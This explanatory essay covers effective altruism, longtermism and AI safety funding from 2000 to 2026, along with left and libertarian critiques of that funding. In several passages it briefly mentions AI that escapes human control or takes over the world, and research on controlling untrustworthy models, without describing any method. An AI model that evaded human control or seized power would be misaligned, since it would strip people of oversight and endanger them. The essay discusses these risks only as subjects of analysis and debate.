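# The political backlash against effective altruist funding of AI safety: left and libertarian critiques of longtermism

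## Effective altruism, longtermism and the case for putting existential risk first

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good. It took shape in the late 2000s and at first focused mostly on global poverty. Many of its members later came to think that advanced AI might destroy humanity. Donors from the movement and technology founders close to it paid for much of the early work on preventing that.

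This work has drawn political attacks from two groups. Critics on the left argue that talk of extinction diverts attention and money from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and job loss, and from the power of the companies that build it. Libertarians, and people who want AI to develop faster, call the same talk a pretext for regulation that would slow progress and protect large firms. By the end of 2026, US government messaging had come to include attacks on effective altruism. Both groups are attacking the same line of reasoning that began with an essay about famine.

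### From famine relief to a ranking of causes

By November 1971, war, a cyclone and poverty had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972) argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* that people in rich countries had a duty to give far more than they did. His principle was that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning should wade in, even though their clothes will get muddy. Singer argued that distance makes no difference, so a stranger ten thousand miles away has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child. He also argued that the duty remains even when millions of other people could give instead.

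Singer's principle does not determine which charity should get the money. An AFP history in The Standard dates efforts to answer that question to 2007, when Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which measures how much good charities do. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least 10 percent of their income to fighting global poverty.

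While GiveWell compares charities, the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours compares whole problems. Its *How to choose which world problem to focus on* tells readers to look for problems that are big in scale (how many people they affect, how severely and for how long) and neglected (few people and resources already go to them). The third test is tractability, or solvability, which *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines as the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve, perhaps 10% or more for an easy problem and 1% for a slow one.

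The good that an extra dollar does is roughly the value of solving the whole problem, multiplied by the share of it that doubling current spending would solve, and divided by current spending. If one problem kills a million people and receives $1 billion, and doubling that would solve 10% of it, the extra money would save 100,000 lives at $10,000 each. If another threatens ten million lives and receives only $10 million, and doubling that would solve just 1% of it, the extra money would also save 100,000 lives, but at $100 each. An extra dollar would therefore do about a hundred times as much good on the second problem, even though it is harder to solve.

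The gaps can be even larger with real inputs. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that in 2016 risks from AI were rated over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world. Readers could change the assumptions in a quiz, which was sensible because the inputs are largely judgement calls. 80,000 Hours draws them mainly from researchers and advisers who work on effective altruism, AI and existential risk, including Coefficient Giving, the funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, but an outsider could reasonably want someone else to check the numbers.

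### Longtermism, weak and strong

Singer argued that physical distance makes no moral difference, and longtermists extend this to distance in time. MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017 and at first used it for what philosophers now call strong longtermism, which probably explains some of the later confusion about what longtermists believe.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, distinguish weak longtermism, the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well, from strong longtermism, the view that impact on the far future is "the most important feature ...". Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, also use the weak version, describing the long-term future as *a* key moral priority, where strong longtermists would call it *the* key moral priority.

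Stated more exactly, the strong thesis is that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future here starts about a hundred years from now. Greaves and MacAskill have in mind decisions about how a society or a philanthropist spends money when any cause is open to them, and how a person chooses a career. They don't claim that the benefits of malaria nets, for example, are small. Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments support only a minimal form of the thesis, which is much weaker than the claim that effects on the far future determine the best option in nearly every choice.

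In public, MacAskill prefers the weak version of longtermism. Replying to Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), he explained that he was more confident in it and that, at current levels of spending, both versions usually support the same actions. This overlap means that rejecting the strong version is not in itself a reason to reject the spending, though a suspicious reader could also take it to mean that the weak version is a front for the strong one.

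### Bostrom's calculation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of existential risk turned longtermism into a case for particular projects. His paper *Existential risks* gave that name to risks that are both global and terminal. A later, more familiar definition covers risks that threaten either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Under this definition, a worldwide tyranny that never ended could qualify without killing everyone, while a nuclear war that killed billions would not if humanity ever recovered.

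Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, then put a number on what is at stake:

1. Leave out space settlement and digital minds, and assume at least 10¹⁶ future human lives, or ten million billion. (A billion people alive at any one time, for a billion years, at a century each, comes to that.)
2. Take an action that cuts the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. As a probability this is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million.
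3. Multiply: 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸. In expectation, the action is worth a hundred million lives.

"In expectation" means weighting each outcome by its probability, so a 1% chance of saving 500 people counts as saving five lives. The action in step 2 almost certainly changes nothing, but it still counts as saving a hundred million lives. At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of about $4,000 per life saved with malaria nets, saving that many people would cost $400 billion.

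The arithmetic in Bostrom's sum is fine, but the result depends on its premises. The sum counts each life that extinction would prevent as a loss. This is a stronger claim than the one that someone born in 2500 will matter as much as someone alive now, which is easy to accept. Singer's argument didn't need the stronger claim, because the refugees he wanted to help already existed. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, observe that many people reject the idea that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. The sum also assumes that humanity, having escaped one danger, will survive the later ones, and Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates of this kind are inflated.

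Someone must then estimate the tiny probability. Greaves and MacAskill do this for three kinds of work, using a main, a low and a very cautious figure for the number of future lives. The table gives their results in lives saved per $100, with malaria nets for comparison.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
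| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Malaria nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the most cautious column, only AI safety saves more lives per $100 than the nets. It also has the weakest evidence of any row. Greaves and MacAskill write that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on its cost-effectiveness, whereas astronomers can count asteroids. The AI figure depends on two assumptions, that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. If both are 0.001% instead, $100 saves 0.001 lives in the same column, which is worse than nets. Greaves and MacAskill consider that combination unreasonable, and they may well be right, but they concede that the matter is contentious.

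Even someone who trusts the estimates might not want to act on them. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand people for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die. They name this problem, "fanaticism", as one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail. They reply that the chances are not so small for society as a whole. They estimate that $1 billion has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, and people wear seat belts against smaller risks. They admit that this reply is weaker for a single donor giving $10,000.

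Finally, the action has to lower the risk, and it is open to doubt whether work on AI safety lowers it or raises it. Greaves and MacAskill think it overly pessimistic to suppose that such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That seems right for research, but I am less sure than they are about institutions. Elon Musk helped create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against dangerous AI, and it became one of the companies advancing the technology fastest.

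### Worrying about AI without longtermism

A person can reject longtermism and still fear AI. Alexander argued in 2022 that if the forecasts are anywhere near right, AI that escapes human control might kill "you and everyone you know", and that no theory about the year 30,000 is needed to object to that. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* compares the situation to a hypothetical malaria project that discovers a new parasite likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people now alive. People would need to establish whether the parasite was real, but they wouldn't have to accept the worldview of those who found it.

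Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify much more government spending on preventing global catastrophes, even if future generations counted for nothing. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% existential risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or 1.85% in a decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, out of a population of fewer than nine billion, so the average American's risk of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The AI estimate, which they call the most speculative, accounts for more than half of the total risk.

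They also think the longtermist argument is the wrong one for a democracy because it "overshoots". If extinction is astronomically bad, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that.

On these terms, it is less clear that AI safety still outranks malaria nets. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. That would save an expected 80,000 of the roughly eight billion people now alive, while $1 billion of nets would save 250,000. Those figures assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. At 1%, the bottom of the range they attribute to expert judgement, the AI safety spending would save an expected 800,000. AI safety can therefore come first without longtermism, but only by a factor of about three, and reasonable disagreement about the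 figures could reverse the ranking.

Leaving out future people also removes a reason for caution. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people now alive, as one of several perspectives. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligent AI could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then raise life expectancy, compared with never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best policy is often to wait, though typically for less than ten years. MacAskill warned in 2022 that people who heard about AI risk without longtermism might decide the benefits to themselves were worth the gamble, and become accelerationists.

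### Safety, ethics and acceleration

Three camps recur in the political dispute. *AI safety* means work to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. *AI ethics* means work on harms such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated corporate power. *Accelerationists* believe AI should develop faster, with few or no legal limits. The best-known accelerationist group, effective accelerationism or e/acc, began online in 2022 in opposition to effective altruism's caution.

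Labels such as "ethics", "safety", "near-term" and "long-term" are poor guides to what people think. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) notes that longtermism is itself an ethical position, and that a biased police algorithm is a safety problem for the person it flags. "Near-term" harms such as discrimination will persist for a long time, and "long-term" ones may arrive within a decade. Both the left and the right include people who take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it.

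Each camp is also divided. The AI safety camp includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, and research teams inside the companies that build it. Bostrom's 2013 calculation is a founding text for the AI safety camp, but Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's 2026 paper a case for accelerationism, a position Häggström finds abhorrent.

Bristow and colleagues attribute the disagreement between AI safety and AI ethics researchers mainly to different views of how likely AI is to escape control. Safety researchers generally expect this to become possible, while ethics researchers consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. The groups also differ in values, with safety researchers inclined to add up benefits across everyone, including future people, and ethics researchers inclined to put the worst-off first. Both groups want stronger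 regulation and support many of the same proposals, which accelerationists oppose.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) shows that a group working on present harms can believe in considering long-term risks too, while rejecting both longtermism and effective altruism. It attributes the two schools' outsized resources to their fit with Silicon Valley's ambitions and with allied political activity, especially from the current US administration. A year later, according to AFP, many in that same administration saw effective altruism as a source of exaggerated fears about AI.

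## Who paid for AI safety work, and how much, 2000 to 2026

The resources that AlgorithmWatch calls outsized were tiny until 2015. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten superhuman AI, but soon turned to making it safe. The institute's best-known early donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who began giving in 2006 and gave more than $1 million over the following years. The first very large gift came in January 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The nonprofit passed much of the money on to researchers, many at universities. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna gave the Future of Life Institute $1 million.

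Moskovitz and Tuna soon became the field's main donors, through Open Philanthropy. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year (Open Philanthropy, *OpenAI general support*, 2017). That was about fifteen times the $1,995,425 it granted the same month to the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017). In October it granted $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

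The biggest of these "AI safety" grants went to OpenAI, which was building advanced AI. The donors knew this, and the grant record of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, describes most of OpenAI's work at the time as advancing the state of the art. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversaw its safety and governance work. Neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

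### Crypto fortunes and a steadier donor

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a large holding of Shiba Inu, a joke currency. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt reported in Techdirt's *2024* that the institute converted the tokens into $665 million, more than sixty times Musk's gift, through the crypto exchange FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research. A year earlier, in Techdirt's *2023*, Weiss-Blatt had written that Musk supplied nearly 90% of the institute's funds, which is hard to reconcile with any count that includes the tokens.

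FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was also a donor. His Future Fund opened in February 2022 and, by its own count, had committed $132 million to AI, pandemics and other causes by the end of June. FTX went bankrupt that November. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimated that the bankruptcy reduced expected longtermist funding by potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The field probably lost more in expected funding than it had ever received from FTX.

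Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has been a steadier funder. He funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $35 million in 89 grants in 2025 and plans to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. His priorities include efforts to restrict AI through measures such as liability laws, speed limits and off-switches.

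### Coefficient Giving's budget

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it said it wanted to serve many donors and not just Moskovitz and Tuna. There is some evidence for this. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much as those donors provided the year before. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, said in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the effective altruist label has "a lot of baggage at this point", though Coefficient still funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

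*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 total. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It expects to give about $2 billion to all causes in 2026, so AI safety has gone from roughly a third of its giving to half.

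The largest grants it names are for research. Resolution, a new organisation under the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million for work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control, is due more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is due $68 million over three years. The annual figures cover only technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (roughly, training and recruiting people), so spending on AI policy may be additional.

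The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to around $550 million for the whole field in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion expected for 2026. These totals are rough because many entries are guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another. The bulletin lists $400 million from Coefficient for 2025, compared with Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, because the bulletin includes some money from a fund for other catastrophic risks. On either figure, Coefficient supplied about 70% of the money in 2025. Its share is expected to fall to around 55% in 2026, mainly because of rapid growth at Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the foundation that owns part of OpenAI.

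### Shares in Anthropic

Several of these donors also invested in a company that builds the technology they worry about. In 2021, Tallinn led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The round valued the company at $623 million, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). The size of Tallinn's stake isn't public, and later rounds have diluted it.

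Moskovitz invested in the same round. Forbes India put the couple's stake at an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025, and it is presumably worth much more now. They had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle early in 2025 so that any large return would go to philanthropy and, in Tuna's words, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". In October 2026 Coefficient committed to giving any equity it receives from for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to a charity that buys malaria nets, to keep its AI policy work independent (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). This removes most of the financial motive that a critic might suspect, but not a funder's wish to see its grantees do well.

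FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic, four times what Anthropic raised in its 2021 funding round. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 to repay creditors, so none of the later gains went to the causes Bankman-Fried had promised to support.

Much larger sums may come from inside Anthropic, which listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion at the offering price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. In August, Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile account, estimated the philanthropic equity in OpenAI and Anthropic together at well over $100 billion, which now looks cautious.

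Very little of this money can be spent yet. The founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable, and the shares fell below the offering price within a week, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The share register in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* also suggests that the giving is at an early stage. Donor-advised funds, which are accounts for money already set aside for charity, own 4.6 million shares that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, can still vote, and he holds another 237 million personally.

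Nothing requires the windfall to go to AI safety. Charities working on global health and animal welfare hope for a share, and Peter Singer, whose essay on famine inspired effective altruism, calls the money a rare chance to address extreme poverty.

### Half a billion and one billion

Critics usually cite a single total for AI safety funding. The best known in 2023 was Weiss-Blatt's figure of half a billion dollars, published that December. It covers grants since 2014 from effective altruist funders, mainly Open Philanthropy but also the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund. Weiss-Blatt took the data from the funders' websites and two public databases of donations. The total excludes money for what Techdirt calls near-term safety concerns, such as fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs.

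The total is believable. It averages about $50 million a year, and the 2017 grants alone account for a noticeable part of it. The article is less convincing when it says the money bought a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" that worked to influence the media and politicians. Some of the money did pay for public campaigning. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, got over 90% of its funds from Open Philanthropy by Weiss-Blatt's count. But the same funding categories also include a great deal of ordinary research. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists $114,000 for the University of California, Santa Cruz, under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". That grant was for adversarial robustness, which means making models harder to fool with doctored inputs, and someone who cares only about present harms would have good reason to want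 it. OpenAI's $30 million belongs to the same programme. A total built from such categories combines grants to laboratories, university departments and lobby groups, so it is a poor measure of how much was spent on persuasion.

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, claimed that a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned Americans against AI. ("Doomer" is a hostile label for people who warn that AI could cause human extinction.) *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg 2025) reports that Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt's research. Weiss-Blatt had explained the arithmetic in a post on X, which is preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*. The half-billion figure had left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Adding it gives $1.165 billion, which Weiss-Blatt rounded to "over $1 Billion".

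By that calculation, 57% of the billion is a single gift of memecoins to one institute. That figure measures what the institute received, while the other $500 million is what funders gave out. An institute can hold its money for decades, so the whole gift should not be counted as campaign spending.

A year before Sacks spoke, Weiss-Blatt had already revised the total up to $1.6 billion. An endnote in Techdirt lists the $665 million again and about $780 million from three Open Philanthropy categories: AI risk, global catastrophic risks in general, and "capacity building" for people who work on them. The last two cover more than AI, since Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risk work includes pandemics. A much narrower count, in a LessWrong overview quoted by Longterm Wiki, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety from 2017 to 2024 at about $336 million. That looks too low, because Coefficient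 says it committed $168 million in 2024 alone, which would leave only about $168 million for the previous seven years. The actual figure for 2017 to 2024 is probably between $336 million and $780 million.

Either way, $1 billion was a plausible figure by the end of 2025. Adding Coefficient's $351 million for that year brings the total from this one funder to between $690 million and $1.13 billion, excluding any Shiba Inu tokens. Sacks's number was roughly right, partly by luck, but his claim that it was "propaganda money" is weaker. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Research makes up a large part of its published grants, which also cover policy and public education. Techdirt lists about $11.8 million for Kurzgesagt and Rational Animations, two YouTube channels that make educational cartoons. That is a substantial sum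 for shaping public opinion, but less than 1% of Weiss-Blatt's $1.6 billion.

Later totals are harder to defend. The New York Post, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, cites a 2026 report from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, which claims that a donor network centred on Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. The Post presents this as spending by "doomers". Adding everything in the funder bulletin for 2025 and 2026 to Weiss-Blatt's $1.6 billion gives only about $3.9 billion, including money not yet given. Coefficient has given $7 billion to all causes over its whole history, and the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to global health, so a good part of the $5.9 billion probably went to things like malaria treatment.

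### Compared with what?

Whether a billion dollars is a lot depends on the comparison. For critics on the left, the natural comparison is with funding for AI ethics. In January 2017, the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the investor Reid Hoffman and others pooled $27 million for research on the ethics and governance of AI. Two months later, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI more than that in one grant.

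The largest effort of this kind since then is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network. In October 2025 it promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, education, labour, culture and security. That averages $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The two sides are therefore not evenly matched, even though Humanity AI's total equals Weiss-Blatt's half-billion.

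| AI safety money | Set beside | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt's total, 2014 to 2023: $500 million | Humanity AI's five-year pledge: $500 million | 1 to 1 |
| Coefficient, 2025: $351 million | Humanity AI, average year: $100 million | 3.5 to 1 |
| Coefficient, 2026: $1 billion | Humanity AI, average year: $100 million | 10 to 1 |
| Coefficient, 2026: $1 billion | Coefficient's other causes, 2026: about $1 billion | 1 to 1 |
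| Coefficient, 2026: $1 billion | Anthropic's costs, third quarter of 2026: about $15 billion | 1 to 15 |

The ten-to-one figure somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Humanity AI is only one coalition, and its members and other foundations also fund AI work outside it. Even if the true total for AI ethics were three times as large, Coefficient alone would still be giving more than three times as much to AI safety. Left-wing critics are right on the narrow point that AI safety has more philanthropic money, and the gap is growing.

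The psychologist Steven Pinker said in 2023 that the half-billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria. That is $5,000 a life, close to Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for bed nets. His complaint about priorities is weakened by the $308 million that Moskovitz and Tuna have given to a single malaria charity, the Malaria Consortium, which is more than half of what Weiss-Blatt found for the whole field of AI risk over a decade. But the complaint is stronger now than it was in 2023, because AI safety now takes half of Coefficient's budget. At $5,000 a life, another billion dollars could save 200,000 people a year.

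All of these sums are small next to what the AI companies spend. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before its listing, gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. This implies costs of about $15 billion in three months, fifteen times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in a year. Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Most of that money buys chips and electricity, so the sums that both sides spend on elections are a better measure of political influence. But if safety money is holding AI back, as accelerationists complain, it is doing so with a small fraction of what the companies spend.

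The companies' wealth is also starting to fund safety work directly. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns 26% of OpenAI, gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, of which just under $2 million went to AI safety, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits. It has since promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", which covers model safety, protection of young users and defence against biological threats. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* guesses that about $250 million of this will go to AI safety. That would be more than Open Philanthropy, the funder most of the critics' calculations focus on, committed to the field in 2024.

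## First objections from left and right, 2014 to 2019

The left and libertarian critiques both predate most effective altruist funding of AI safety. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, and Musk's $10 million gift was by far the largest sum in the field. But the idea was already getting more publicity. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that machines far more intelligent than people could take over the world, and Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking brought the warning to a much wider audience.

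The main arguments in the backlash against effective altruism were in print by the middle of 2016. Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who had followed the movement since 2013, had written some of them. In *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* (2022), he wrote that the movement now faced a backlash "of a kind that didn't exist in its early years", which he attributed to its billions of dollars and its political ambitions. This is probably true of the volume of criticism.

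### The conference at Google

From 31 July to 2 August 2015, effective altruists met at Google's campus in Mountain View, California. Matthews attended and admired the movement's work on poverty and factory farming, but left worried. His Vox article, which NextBillion excerpted as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), describes the movement as very white, very male, full of tech workers and drifting from global poverty towards AI. Several people at the conference called poverty a "rounding error" by comparison. Matthews thought this was because "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science research was the best way to save the world.

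Matthews also attacked the arithmetic behind the "rounding error" remark. When he raised doubts about AI risk, people commonly answered that even a minuscule chance of reducing it beat fighting poverty, because 10⁵² people might exist in the future. Bostrom's estimate of that number assumes that humanity travels between stars and runs minds on computers. Matthews responded with the Pascal's Mugging puzzle, which *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reproduces. A wizard announces that humanity will die out unless you hand over $10 for a spell. The wizard is almost certainly lying, but with 10⁵² lives at stake, anyone who accepts this reasoning about AI risk should pay.

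Matthews's underlying complaint was that people make the probabilities up. Giving $1,000 to MIRI might cut the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save an astronomical number of lives, or by 10⁻⁶⁶, which would save practically none, and he didn't believe anyone could tell which. Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that nothing is as unlikely as 10⁻⁶⁶. He imagined a researcher who, seconds before switching on a dangerous AI, is hit by a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb, during a tied Trump–Sanders election and after winning the lottery twice. Alexander put the odds of all that at about 10⁻⁶⁵, which is ten times more likely than Matthews's figure.

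Alexander wins that exchange, but Matthews could have made his point with less extreme numbers. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious figures, which allow for 10¹⁴ future lives, $1,000 spent on AI safety cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 10⁻¹¹. Malaria nets do more good if the true reduction is below about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and even Matthews's optimistic guess of 10⁻¹⁷ is well below that. Nobody has measured the reduction, and an overestimate of a few thousandfold would be enough to rank AI safety above malaria nets when the nets do more good.

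Other effective altruists denied that they relied on tiny probabilities. MIRI called it a common misconception that AI was a low-probability risk. Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, pointed out that MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky, had invented Pascal's Mugging as an unsolved puzzle, not as a reason to donate. But in a comment under Carey's post, another attendee of the conference confirmed hearing the argument that Matthews described. It seems that some supporters still made the argument after the organisations had dropped it.

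The jibe about computer scientists was weaker. *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* replied that the first people to worry about AI were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, and its own author had been studying genetics and economics. Carey added that if none of them had known any computer science, critics would have dismissed them as amateurs.

According to Carey, Matthews spent only one paragraph on AI risk itself, and began it by questioning whether AI was possible. Carey answered that the median AI researcher expected even odds of human-level AI somewhere between 2035 and 2050. By 2026 that doubt had largely gone, and the dates looked, if anything, too late. Some people who had argued for prioritizing global poverty in 2015 also had second thoughts. One who had made that case at the conference wrote seven years later, in *Revisiting Why Global Poverty*,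 that they weren't happy with how the talk had treated existential risk.

### Effective altruism and power

Later in 2015, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan drew on Matthews's report in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books. She accepted that effective altruists could compare simple interventions such as bed nets and deworming, and halfway through the book she set up a regular donation to a charity that MacAskill recommended. But she objected that the method has little to add once a problem becomes political.

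MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. He put the historical odds of such a student becoming a member of parliament at one in thirty, and the expected value of trying at £8 million. Srinivasan asked what value the same method would assign to becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary. To answer, someone would have to estimate the value and probability of a society unlike any that exists, so in practice the calculations favour working within existing institutions. She complained that MacAskill's book ignored the deep causes of poverty, such as debt, imperialism and the exploitation of labour, and that the movement studied power only to align itself with it.

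She used AI to illustrate the opposite fault, where a calculation based on very uncertain figures gives people the answer they want. She observed that Thiel, Tallinn and Musk all funded research on existential risk, and asked who wouldn't want to believe that their own work had overwhelming humanitarian significance. Together, the two complaints amount to a charge of inconsistency. If the movement is willing to guess the odds of stopping a machine takeover, it has no obvious excuse for not guessing the odds of changing the economic system. Effective altruists can reply that revolutions tend to go badly, but they would still need to do the calculation.

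Srinivasan was less fair when she wrote that the movement's favoured solution was more AI research, and therefore more spending on computers. MIRI was trying to make AI safe, not to build it. Her description looked more accurate two years later, when Open Philanthropy's largest early grant in the field went to OpenAI.

She gave no date for powerful AI, but called the risk "hypothetical" and the chance of doing anything about it extremely remote. The first description is much harder to defend now that a single company has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Her argument about power doesn't depend on a forecast, and it became stronger when Tallinn, one of the donors she named, led a funding round for Anthropic. Effective altruists took the review well. *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* called it some of the most thoughtful outside criticism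 in some time and urged readers to learn from it.

### Bias now, superintelligence later

In June 2016, Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, published the most influential early version of the left's critique, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, in the New York Times. She made a *distraction argument*, the claim that warnings of extinction take attention, money or legislation away from harms AI already causes. Crawford wrote that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, while developers were already building sexism and racism into the software that sorts people into categories.

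Crawford's example was software that American judges used to assess whether defendants would reoffend, which the news organisation ProPublica had investigated a month earlier. The software wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk at twice the rate of black defendants. Outsiders couldn't establish why, because the company that made the software kept its formulas secret.

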